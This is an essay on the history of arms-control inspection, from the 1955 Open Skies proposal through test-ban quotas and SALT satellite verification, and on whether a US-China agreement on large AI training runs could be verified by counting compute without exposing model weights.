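# Arms-control inspection that excludes core technology, and whether AI compute can be verified without inspecting model weights

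## What an inspector must learn and what the host wants to keep secret

Verification, in arms control, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States have done it with spies, satellites, aircraft and inspectors on the ground. Since the disarmament talks of the 1920s, they have argued about how much the other side gets to see, including over the 1955 Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial photography. Governments will sometimes let a rival count their missiles but not study how they work. Researchers now ask whether a state could similarly show that it is following a rule on AI training without exposing the trained model.

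*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as its reference case a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation and submit each one to monitoring. The deal gives each side warning of the other's large runs but does not limit the size of the models either may train. AI laboratories and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical body would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access when it found discrepancies.

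### Chips, operations and weights

A large AI model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and its architecture, which determines how those numbers combine with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far off the outputs are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Both training and inference run on AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number a job uses is its compute.

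Suppose the two states set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed, so one chip would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. Thirty thousand of them, running at 40% of that speed, would need about three months. Newer chips shorten the time, but a run of this size still needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Compute therefore appeals to people looking for something to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that compute is physical, detectable and countable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It adds that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

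The weights hold the value produced by all that spending, and they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who copies the file and knows the architecture can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. The thief can also retrain it for other purposes, remove its trained refusals, or search for inputs that make it fail, which matters if a rival's army or banks depend on it. Stolen weights are a finished product, whereas someone who steals a warhead drawing still needs plutonium. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original.

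*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's work into checking declared uses of compute and looking for undeclared ones. For declared uses, the inspector checks that the host produced the model in the way it claims and that the model, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared uses, the inspector checks that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that there are no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. Under Daley's agreement, the inspector would use the first set of checks to catch a host that reports a run as smaller than it was, and the second to catch a host that never reported a run at all, which is the violation the other side fears most.

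The host wants to keep its training data and code secret as well as the model weights. Daley adds to this list how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

### Why some agreements fail although both sides want them

States sign few arms-control agreements, even though agreements could save them money spent on arms races. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states hold back because an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. The paper rejects the usual explanation, fear of cheating, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

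They put the argument into a bargaining model. State B can arm in secret, and state A watches. In each period arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides the race, *G* the gain to B from arming successfully rather than being caught and punished, and δ, a little below 1, the weight on the next period. A deal can hold B only if

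δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose, since A withdraws the reward if the arming succeeds, which everyone then sees, or if it fails but A notices. The faster B can arm, and the more the new weapon is worth, the better A's detection has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection A needs the transparency requirement.

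B can raise τ by opening up. But openness may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and A cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. Above some level of openness, A does better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. This maximum level is the security requirement. If the minimum openness needed for verification exceeds it, no level of inspection is acceptable to both states, and they go without an agreement that would benefit them both.

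One result bears directly on AI. In the model, a deal is always possible if inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A sees any arming at once and can respond just as it would have without the deal, so signing leaves it no worse off. This is the theoretical case for spending years on instruments that give only a yes or no. It rests on generous assumptions, including that honest states never set off false alarms.

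By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction took place at sites tied to Saddam Hussein's own safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal protection. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Tapes of his meetings record officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

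Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships without any inspection, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction. They reached no such deal on air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain did not want inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A state with fewer working AI chips than its rivals suppose would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, since they could reveal its weakness.

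The trade-off can also ease. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors having the same rights at its own plants. The two governments settled on narrower inspections and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

These cases show that the mechanism is real, but they are weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure what share of those races fear of inspection explains. Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home can block a deal only because intrusive monitoring is usually too dangerous to offer. Daley's account of the 1963 test-ban talks suggests that politics also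 determines how much verification a government demands. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

All of this assumes that both sides want a deal. Daley concedes that a state that expects AI to give it a decisive lead has no reason to warn others of its progress. Donald Trump made nearly the same point in September 2026, when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The same summit still produced a channel for AI-related incidents. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has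 explained how this would work. Research is further along than diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together.

### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The severity of this trade-off depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe compared two dozen kinds of weapons technology using two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely an inspector has to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else the inspector sees. Prospects for arms control are best when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology has few uses, and worst in the opposite case.

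Missile silos come close to the good extreme, but missiles were further from it in 1964, when the superpowers discussed a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles then shared boosters and launch facilities. The United States wanted inspectors on site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. Satellites had also improved, so the superpowers could agree limits without on-site inspections.

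A fermenter is close to the worst case for an inspector because the same steel tank can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment warned that producing a militarily significant quantity of agent could take only days. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that other states struggled to detect. Vaynman and Volpe's variables partly explain why the treaty lacks inspections. It also mattered that the United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and saw little reason for the Soviet Union to cheat.

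Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same ratings as modern biotechnology. In both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, military use is narrow, and civilian use is widespread. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. They attribute this to the chemical industry, which by the 1990s was mature, used to regulators, and had few secrets that would help a competitor much. Biotechnology firms had many such secrets and fought inspection. Wide civilian use therefore does not rule out inspection by itself. Whether inspection is feasible also depends heavily on how much firms still have to hide, and in this respect an AI laboratory looks more like a biotechnology firm than a chemical manufacturer.

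Like a silo, a data centre is large and fixed, and it uses a lot of power. Like a fermenter, it has many uses, since the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or analyse photographs for an intelligence service. The reference case depends on the size of a training run, not its purpose, so an inspector need not decide whether a model is military. But the inspector must still tell one very large training run from many small ones, or from months of inference. Records of how the chips connect, how busy they are and what passes between them would settle this, but those records are close to the things the host wants to protect. An inspector who collects only totals over time may still be able to infer something about a laboratory's schedule.

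### Three meanings of "without inspecting the weights"

On the strictest reading, no part of the verification system has access to the weights. Inspectors count chips, photograph buildings and read electricity meters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and chip-to-chip traffic monitors that engineers could add to existing hardware, but says such devices cannot verify internal information about the computation. They help bound how much computing took place and give at best indirect evidence of its purpose.

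Under a looser reading, a machine may process the weights as long as no inspector can read them. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which protects data even while the chip is processing it. A developer could supply a model, and an evaluator could supply a set of tests. Both would review the code beforehand, and each would learn only the final result. The Board doubts that this protection would hold against every state-level attacker. Alternatively, the host could run the computation on its own machines and hand over a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

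On the loosest reading, an inspector sees the weights, or works within reach of them, under restrictions on what may leave the room. The nearest current proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants independent evaluators inside AI laboratories with the same access as an employee. In an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao contrasts this with China's rules, under which regulators can inspect training data and algorithms but no outside evaluator has a continuing place in the laboratory. Neither arrangement admits inspectors from a rival country. Most people would also call such access inspecting the weights, so a method that needs it does not count as verification without inspection of the weights in the strict sense. Whether a training limit can be verified while the weights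 stay secret depends on which of these readings the parties mean.

### What it proves, what it reveals, whose equipment

The same three questions apply to every method, and they need separate answers. For example, an electricity meter at a data centre's fence measures how much energy the site drew, but it does not show that the chips were training a model, and it does not help inspectors with a second site that nobody has found.

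A monthly total of a laboratory's compute use reveals little, but a reading every second might reveal the timing of its experiments. The host therefore needs more than the inspector's promise to look only at the total. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the missing element demonstrable control, meaning that both sides can set what an instrument collects and the host can confirm that it collects nothing more. To prove what the instrument cannot do, however, the inspector may have to disclose how it works. Satellites largely avoid this problem because they were already observing the host before any agreement.

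Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could have full access and report only whether the host complies, provided that both sides believe it is honest and that no spy service has infiltrated it. That belief can fail, as it did in Iraq. A sealed device is meant to do the third party's job, but the two sides may then distrust whoever made it. The host may fear that the inspector's meter hides a transmitter, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged its own meter to read low. Baker and colleagues note that one side may also distrust the supplier of security features inside AI chips, so they also consider separate devices that both sides vet before anyone attaches them.

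## The 1955 Open Skies proposal and the dispute over what inspectors could see

The first American plan for inspecting nuclear technology would have kept almost nothing from inspectors. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, and license and inspect the rest. No government could use a veto to shield a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and the Baruch Plan was never adopted.

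By 1955 the Soviet Union had bombs too, and inspectors could no longer hope to find them all. A plutonium bomb needs only a few kilograms of the metal, and a shielded bomb in a warehouse emits very little radiation that instruments could detect from a distance. To check whether a state has hidden any plutonium, inspectors have to estimate how much its plants have ever produced and subtract what it declares. An error in that calculation could leave enough material for hidden bombs unaccounted for.

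A study that the US State and Defense Departments finished in January 1960 gives an idea of how large the error might be. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr 2010), a collection of declassified documents on attempts to stop the production of bomb material, reports that officials put the line between poor and good odds of detection at about 1% of a year's output, even with inspectors inside the plants. American plants were then making enough material for more than 7,000 weapons a year, so 1% would have been enough for about 70. Past production was even harder to verify, because no inspector had watched it.

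### From abolishing bombs to warning of attack

Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, told the Soviet, British and French leaders on 21 July that the United States had found no inspection method that could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, and that as far as he knew nobody else had either. He concluded that many past disarmament proposals had promised more than inspection could support. The Soviet government had already acknowledged on 10 May that a state could make atomic weapons in secret despite international controls.

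The admission had already changed policy in Washington. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for 26 May, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, recommended that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. He also raised the possibility of concentrating on the means of delivering them. Bombers are harder to hide than bombs because they need runways and crews. If each side could watch the other's bombers, neither could expect to destroy the other in a single surprise attack.

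Stassen's scheme depended on each country reporting flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance. An inspector who came across an unreported column of tanks could treat the lack of notice as a good sign of hostile intent, without having to guess what the tanks were for. Daley's agreement on AI training works the same way, with training runs in place of troop movements.

The technical finding that inspectors could not locate every bomb was real, but it also suited the American government. In the autumn of 1955 Britain suggested that an international group of scientists look for ways to detect past, present and future production of bomb material. The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for 13 October record John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, pointing out that the United States had given the lack of a detection method as its chief reason for no longer agreeing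 to a ban. If the scientists found one, the American position would be exposed. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the country's security depended on nuclear weapons and would do so indefinitely.

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the British idea for another reason. An international group would need information that the United States could not agree to share, so he preferred that each country set up its own group. He wanted to protect what the United States knew, including whatever would help a scientist detect another country's production, which suggests that inspectors may have as much to hide as their hosts.

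### Blueprints, cameras and control posts

At Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete "blueprint" of their military establishments. Each would also provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air. The visitors could take any pictures they chose and bring them home to study. Eisenhower called this only a beginning, and wanted the powers to test inspection methods step by step before they reduced any armaments.

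The outline plan that Stassen gave to the UN disarmament subcommittee on 30 August explained "blueprint" as the identity, strength, command structure and location of each side's main forces, together with a list of its military plants and installations, so the term did not refer to engineering drawings. Ground observers and aircraft would check the lists. Aerial photographs were therefore meant to verify a declaration, and a photograph of an airfield would matter mainly if the airfield, or the bombers on it, did not appear in the inventory.

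The Soviet plan of 10 May would have placed people at fixed control posts, as part of a larger programme for reducing armed forces and banning nuclear weapons in stages. Premier Nikolai Bulganin raised the plan again at Geneva, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* records. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control* (1955) that the posts would be at airports, seaports, main roads and railway junctions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that they were meant to reveal any forward movement of a country's forces. Eisenhower took this to mean that the Russians were preoccupied with land war.

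These methods differ in how much they reveal. An observer at a railway junction sees only passing trains. The host country knows where the observer is and can send anything it likes by another line, which protects its secrets but also lets it cheat. An aircraft with a camera photographs whatever lies below, including things that have nothing to do with the agreement. However, an observer at a railway junction is poorly placed to warn of a nuclear attack by air.

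Each plan could make up for some of the other's gaps, and Eisenhower was willing to have both. He told Khrushchev that the Soviet plan was impractical because it needed so many inspectors, but offered to accept it if the Soviets accepted his. Khrushchev did not answer. In October the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, asked why a draft UN resolution did not combine the two proposals. Dulles explained that the United States would accept ground inspection in exchange for Soviet acceptance of the aerial plan, but that he would rather wait for the Soviets to ask for it.

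Stassen wanted to begin with a trial in a strip of territory perhaps one or two hundred miles wide. Dulles objected that Eisenhower had in effect invited the Russians into his house to see whatever was in it, and that a trial would limit the invitation to one room. He said the Soviets might accept a trial to avoid wider inspection. Stassen thought a successful trial could just as easily push them into accepting the whole programme. Neither man had any evidence for his view, since nobody had tried such an inspection.

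It was also undecided who would carry out the inspections. In May Stassen had rejected neutral commissions like those that supervised the Korean armistice, and wanted Americans and Soviets to take part in the inspections themselves. When Soviet diplomats called on him in August, they asked two or three times about the panels that would carry out test inspections, and whether these would be mixed or made up of national delegations. Stassen told them the panels would probably be mixed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955).

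Weeks after Eisenhower made his offer, the American ambassador to the United Nations had similar questions. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, Lodge (1955) asked Stassen how many people would be on the panel, which countries they would come from, who would pay them, and whether they would be soldiers, scientists or industrial experts. He also asked how the objects to inspect would be chosen, and whether they would be military or civilian, nuclear or conventional.

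### What the plans left outside inspection

In his public offer at Geneva, Eisenhower made no exception for secret technology, listed no forbidden places, and put no limit on the photographs. Someone reading only that speech could conclude that everything was open to inspection.

The exception appears a week later, at a private meeting of the National Security Council (1955) on 28 July. Stassen interrupted a discussion of Open Skies to say that the government should make clear that the plan did not involve exchanging nuclear weapon designs. Eisenhower replied that of course it did not. He said the purpose was to end the possibility of a massive surprise attack, and nobody needed to know how a warhead worked to do that.

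This exclusion covers only nuclear weapon designs. Neither man extended it to the designs of aircraft or missiles, the equipment inside factories, or methods of producing bomb material. They may have seen no need to, since an exchange of force lists would not include such things and a camera cannot photograph them through a roof. The remark should not be read as a general rule protecting technology.

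Two months earlier, Eisenhower had wanted much more than aerial inspection. On 26 May he told the Council that an international control commission should have the right to investigate sites where nuclear devices "were stored or produced", as well as the means of delivering them. He said it should also be able to put radar stations anywhere in any country. He was describing a full system of arms control, whereas the July offer was a first step, so the two positions are consistent. Inspectors could also count the crates in a weapons store without seeing the design of the weapons inside. But an inspector inside a warhead factory will learn something about how to make warheads, and Eisenhower did not explain at either meeting how he would prevent that.

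At a National Security Council meeting on 26 January 1956, Stassen proposed that if the Soviet Union opened itself to aerial inspection and "external nuclear inspection", the United States would agree that all future nuclear production would be for peaceful purposes. He expected this to take perhaps two years after the Soviet Union accepted the Geneva plan.

The minutes do not record Stassen defining the phrase or anyone asking him to. He may have meant that inspectors would stay outside the plants and measure what went in and came out. He may also have meant that the inspectors would be outsiders rather than the host's own officials, in which case they might have been free to go anywhere. Only the first reading would show that the United States was already designing inspections around the secrets of its factories in 1956.

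By the 1960s, protecting technology had become an explicit concern. In 1961 a panel under James Perkins studied how to check a halt in the production of bomb material. Burr reports that the panel thought inspectors would need a "high degree of access" to detect diversions and prove the existence of a secret plant. It warned that either side could lose an advantage in production technology through such access. The panel expected that 350 inspectors in the Soviet Union would have a high probability of catching a yearly diversion equal to 2% or more of the 1963 Soviet stockpile.

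Three years later the United States proposed a way around part of this problem. At the Geneva disarmament talks in June 1964, American delegates suggested that inspectors of uranium enrichment plants stay outside the buildings, measure the electricity going in and the uranium crossing the perimeter, and compare these with the output that the host declared. Plants at the time pushed uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which took enormous amounts of power, so the power supply limited how much a plant could enrich. The uranium going in also had to match what came out. Inspectors could therefore check the declared output without learning the secret design of the barriers.

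American officials did not think this would work everywhere. They wanted complete access to the chemical plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a limited number of inspections at suspected secret sites. In the 1964 proposal, how close inspectors came depended on what outside measurements could rule out. That is the clearest early example of the kind of inspection people now hope to apply to AI, but it doesn't prove what Stassen meant eight years earlier.

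A power meter at a data centre's fence works on the same principle as the one outside an enrichment plant. But enriched uranium has to leave through a gate and inspectors can weigh it, while a trained model can leave over a cable, so inspectors at the perimeter have no equivalent of the uranium balance.

### Thirty thousand inspectors or one thousand

At its January 1956 meeting, the Council argued over the size of the inspection force. Stassen wanted 30,000 to 40,000 people. He showed his colleagues charts of the Soviet bloc's area, borders, major airfields, rail junctions and seaports, and said that half measures would only give the United States a false impression of its security. He thought it better to have no agreement if the Soviet Union refused to open up to inspection.

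In return for all this, Stassen offered little disarmament. During the first year of inspection, the United States might reduce its forces from 2.8 million people to 2.5 million, provided the Soviets did the same, and cut its defence budget by about 5%. It would keep its existing nuclear weapons and continue testing new ones. The Joint Chiefs opposed even this reduction until the inspection system had proved effective.

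Dulles predicted that the Soviet Union would never accept inspection on such a scale, and he doubted that world opinion would consider the offer sincere. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model gives a reason to take his objection seriously. In the model, the less a deal saves the two sides, the better detection has to be. Stassen's package required very demanding inspection and offered little in return.

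Dulles asked his colleagues to consider limiting bombers, missiles and submarines instead, which a much smaller inspection system could check. He argued that counting soldiers was the hardest kind of inspection, because a totalitarian state could expand its army quickly and quietly, and that inspectors could not find hidden nuclear weapons. Under the smaller system, he said, "perhaps as few as a thousand inspectors" in the Soviet Union would be enough to prevent a surprise attack.

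In the State Department's *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President's Special Assistant (Stassen)*, dated the day of the meeting, Dulles attributed the figure of 1,000 inspectors to Stassen's own task force on air inspection. He described the finding more cautiously in the letter than in the meeting, writing that fewer than a thousand inspectors could achieve "a significant degree of warning", not that they could prevent an attack. Warning of an attack is also a different task from checking a limit on bombers. Dulles did not separate these tasks in the meeting, so the figures of 1,000 and 40,000 were not quite alternatives for the same job.

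Dulles still had a good argument about what to count. In a second State Department *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President's Special Assistant (Stassen)*, sent in February, he called manpower "an extremely elusive element" and proposed controlling selected major weapons instead. Tanks, aircraft and ships take time to build and need large factories. Inspecting them, he wrote, would be much less "pervasive and onerous" for both countries than checking reductions across the board. The case for counting AI chips rests on similar grounds. Dulles admitted, though, that he knew of no specific study of controls on selected weapons, and he asked for one.

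Wilson suspected that far fewer inspectors would be enough if they had complete freedom of movement. Stassen replied that any system needed an elaborate communications network, which alone would require many thousands of people. Wilson's suggestion reflects a recurring trade-off in arms control, in which a state can admit fewer foreigners if it lets each of them go further. Eisenhower did not believe that the size of the system alone would ever decide the Soviet answer.

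Wilson also thought the Council was giving too much attention to inspection and too little to what the United States would do about a violation. Radford feared that once Washington had made a disarmament offer, pressure from allies would stop it from withdrawing even if the Soviets cheated, and he cited the Korean armistice as an example. Better detection would not solve this problem, because the United States could discover a violation and still feel unable to respond.

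Eisenhower declined to approve the plan, even conditionally. He asked for a draft speech to test how allies and world opinion would react, and authorised Stassen to sound out the British without showing them everything. The dispute over whether inspection required 40,000 inspectors or 1,000 remained unresolved, but it did not need to be settled yet because Moscow had accepted neither system.

### The charge of espionage

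On the day of Eisenhower's offer, Dulles (1955), in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, reported the Soviet reaction at the buffet after the session. Khrushchev, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov and the defence minister Georgy Zhukov said the plan merely extended both sides' existing intelligence efforts and was no substitute for banning atomic weapons and reducing armaments. Khrushchev separately told Eisenhower that he thought it impractical and mainly propaganda.

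Eisenhower answered that the plan would ease tensions and so make reductions possible later. When Khrushchev complained the next day about people who made proposals expecting a refusal, Eisenhower replied, "Take me up on my proposal." The offer also gave the Soviets the same right to fly over the United States, which mattered to the American case but made some Americans nervous. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet reconnaissance planes dropping nuclear bombs at the same moment, and Dulles had to point out that the plan need involve relatively few aircraft.

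The plan gave both sides equal rights, but the Soviet Union had more to lose. Much of what Soviet cameras would photograph in the United States was already on public maps or in newspapers. The Soviet Union kept such things secret, and its secrecy was a military asset because an attacker could not bomb airfields without knowing where they were. Wilson told the Council in July 1955 that the plan would reduce fear, since each state would know the location of potential enemy forces. He was right, but each state could also use those locations to choose targets.

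American officials understood that the United States stood to gain from inspection. When the Council debated a halt in the production of bomb material in February 1960, Eisenhower argued that checking it would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union". The Perkins panel made the same point in 1961. These remarks make the Soviet objection hard to dismiss. If the Soviets opened their country to inspection, their main rival would learn a great deal that it could use in a war, whatever its leaders intended by the offer. But the remarks concern a later proposal, with inspectors on the ground, so they do not prove that Eisenhower designed Open Skies as an intelligence operation.

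The 1955 plan had no means of reducing this risk and gave the host none of what Vaynman calls demonstrable control. Eisenhower's proposal let each side photograph what it wanted and take the film away, because the openness was supposed to be reassuring. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 later limited the cameras and let both sides see the film.

The charge that the proposal was propaganda also had some basis. Lodge wrote to Stassen that it had won the United States a position of unprecedented advantage, and that the country should "worry" the idea "like a dog with a bone". In January 1956 Dulles told the Council that disarmament proposals were "probably an operation in public relations". He did not expect real disarmament until the Russians showed good faith, but thought the United States must seem to strive for it or lose its allies. Stassen objected that the best public relations would come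 from proposals the government was prepared to carry out. Eisenhower seems to have believed in the plan more than Dulles did. He told the Council that if the danger of surprise could be eliminated, no one would attack.

### Evasion teams and experts on surprise attack

Outside government, researchers had begun to study inspection from the evader's point of view. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament* in 1958. His general report covers methods of secret production and ways to check inventories, with separate treatment of missiles, radiation and biological warfare. It also has a chapter on evasion teams, groups that played the part of a cheating government and devised ways to get past the inspectors.

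The volume includes papers by Walter Levison on the capabilities and limits of aerial inspection, Jesse Burkhead on checking government finances, and Jay Orear on detecting nuclear tests. Eisenhower had raised Burkhead's subject at Geneva, when he conceded that no accounting method could establish a country's true military spending. Melman also wrote about "inspection by the people", which meant encouraging ordinary citizens to report violations. This was a sensible response to the limits of aerial photography. Aerial photographs can show that a state has built a factory in a forest, but someone who works there is more likely to know what it makes.

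Experts sent by five Western and five Communist governments met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958 for a technical study of ways to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted to start with the weapons, examining how bombers, missiles and ground forces prepare for an attack and which signs an observer could see. They wanted to leave the political decisions to others.

The Soviet delegation rejected this division of the subject. It proposed ground posts and a zone of aerial photography in Europe, but tied them to political measures, including cuts in foreign forces there and a ban on nuclear weapons in both parts of Germany. In Moscow's view, inspection alone would give the West information about Soviet forces while leaving the forces Moscow feared in place. The Western experts replied that they had no authority to negotiate about Germany. The conference ended without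 an agreed report.

The failure came from how each side defined the problem and had little to do with cameras or radar. Each definition suited the forces that side already had, and no measurement could show which was right. Experts can estimate how many hours of warning a given post would provide, but the governments that sent them must decide whether to let in foreign observers before a rival has withdrawn any troops.

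### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators working on a nuclear test ban did discuss specific, small numbers of inspections. Other countries could detect a test in the air by collecting its radioactive debris, but they had to detect underground tests mainly with seismometers, which at the time could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of some of these ambiguous events each year to look for physical evidence of a test.

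Khrushchev thought every inspection could be used for spying, but in December 1962 he wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three a year, along with three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. He believed an American negotiator had told the Soviets that about that many inspections would be enough, which was not the Kennedy administration's position. American negotiators had once asked for about twenty inspections. Early in 1963 they came down to seven, but Khrushchev stayed at three.

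Increasing the number of inspections from three to seven a year would roughly double the chance of visiting the site of a secret test. Suppose that instruments record 70 ambiguous events in a year and that six of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose three events at random, they have about a 24% chance of visiting at least one test. If they choose seven, the chance is about 48%. If only one of the 70 events is a secret test, the chances are about 4% and 10%.

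| Secret tests among 70 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4% | 10% |
| Six | 24% | 48% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would pick the events that looked most like explosions, but they might also do worse because they could reach the right area and not find the evidence. Either way, seven visits were appreciably better than three, but still far from certain to catch a test. A government that thought one missed test would be a disaster should have rejected both numbers, while one that only wanted to deter a long series of tests might have accepted either, particularly if the cheater would lose the treaty after being caught once.

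The two governments also disagreed about more than the number of inspections. An inspection could mean a few people with a map or a large party with helicopters and drilling equipment, and it could cover a valley or a province. The United States wanted to discuss these details alongside the quota, while the Soviet negotiators wanted to settle the quota first. For a host worried about espionage, three visits with wide freedom of movement might be worse than seven short ones along an agreed route. The negotiations ended before the two governments could find out whether they could trade more inspections for tighter limits on each one.

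They dropped underground tests from the agreement instead. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. It required no inspectors, and both sides went on testing underground.

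## How overflights and satellites verify from a distance

The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960, and the Soviet Union began flying camera satellites two years later. Each government could now take many of the pictures that Eisenhower had asked for in his 1955 Open Skies proposal without the other's permission. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for such equipment and anything else a state uses to monitor another without entering its territory. Satellites are the best-known kind, but radars and ships that track missile tests also count.

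In 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. Under both, each side would check the other with its own national technical means, and would not interfere with the other's or use deliberate concealment to impede them. Blinding a satellite with a laser would therefore be a violation, as would camouflaging a new missile silo. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

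The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as concealment and what was ordinary work. In the 1970s, American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos while upgrading them, and the Soviet Union complained that its satellites could not see the work. The United States replied that the shelters were there to keep out the weather, but later made them smaller. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned silo shelters that impede verification.

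The negotiators left national technical means undefined. The American government did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until President Carter mentioned them in October 1978. This secrecy made it harder for the Soviets to work out what the cameras could see and how to hide from them. It also kept governments from easily publishing evidence of violations they had spotted.

### Counting launchers instead of warheads

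Satellites could find missile silos because each one took months to dig and had a heavy door, a fence and an access road. Missile submarines were built at a few known shipyards and had rows of hatches on their decks. Satellites could not see warheads, which are cones about the size of a person and sit inside a missile's nose or in a bunker. Negotiators therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, rather than warheads.

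The interim agreement barred both sides from starting new silos for long-range missiles. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launch tubes on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 tubes on 44. A submarine with 16 tubes counted as 16 even if some were empty, so an analyst only had to count hatches.

The weakness of this approach was that one missile could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Both countries deployed more of these missiles during the 1970s and added thousands of warheads without breaking the limits on launchers.

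SALT II, which never entered into force, used flight tests to determine which missiles counted as carrying several independently aimed warheads. Missile tests happened in the open, and radars could count the warheads as they came down. If a state had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every silo that had held or launched such a missile counted too, and so did every other silo of the same type.

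The rule caused the most trouble at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had 180 silos that looked much alike from above. Some held the SS-19, which carried six warheads, and others held the older SS-11, which could not aim warheads at separate targets. Satellite images could not show which missile was behind each door, so the Soviet Union agreed to count all 180 as silos for multiple-warhead missiles. In June 1979 it declared 608 launchers for multiple-warhead land-based missiles, 212 below the ceiling of 820.

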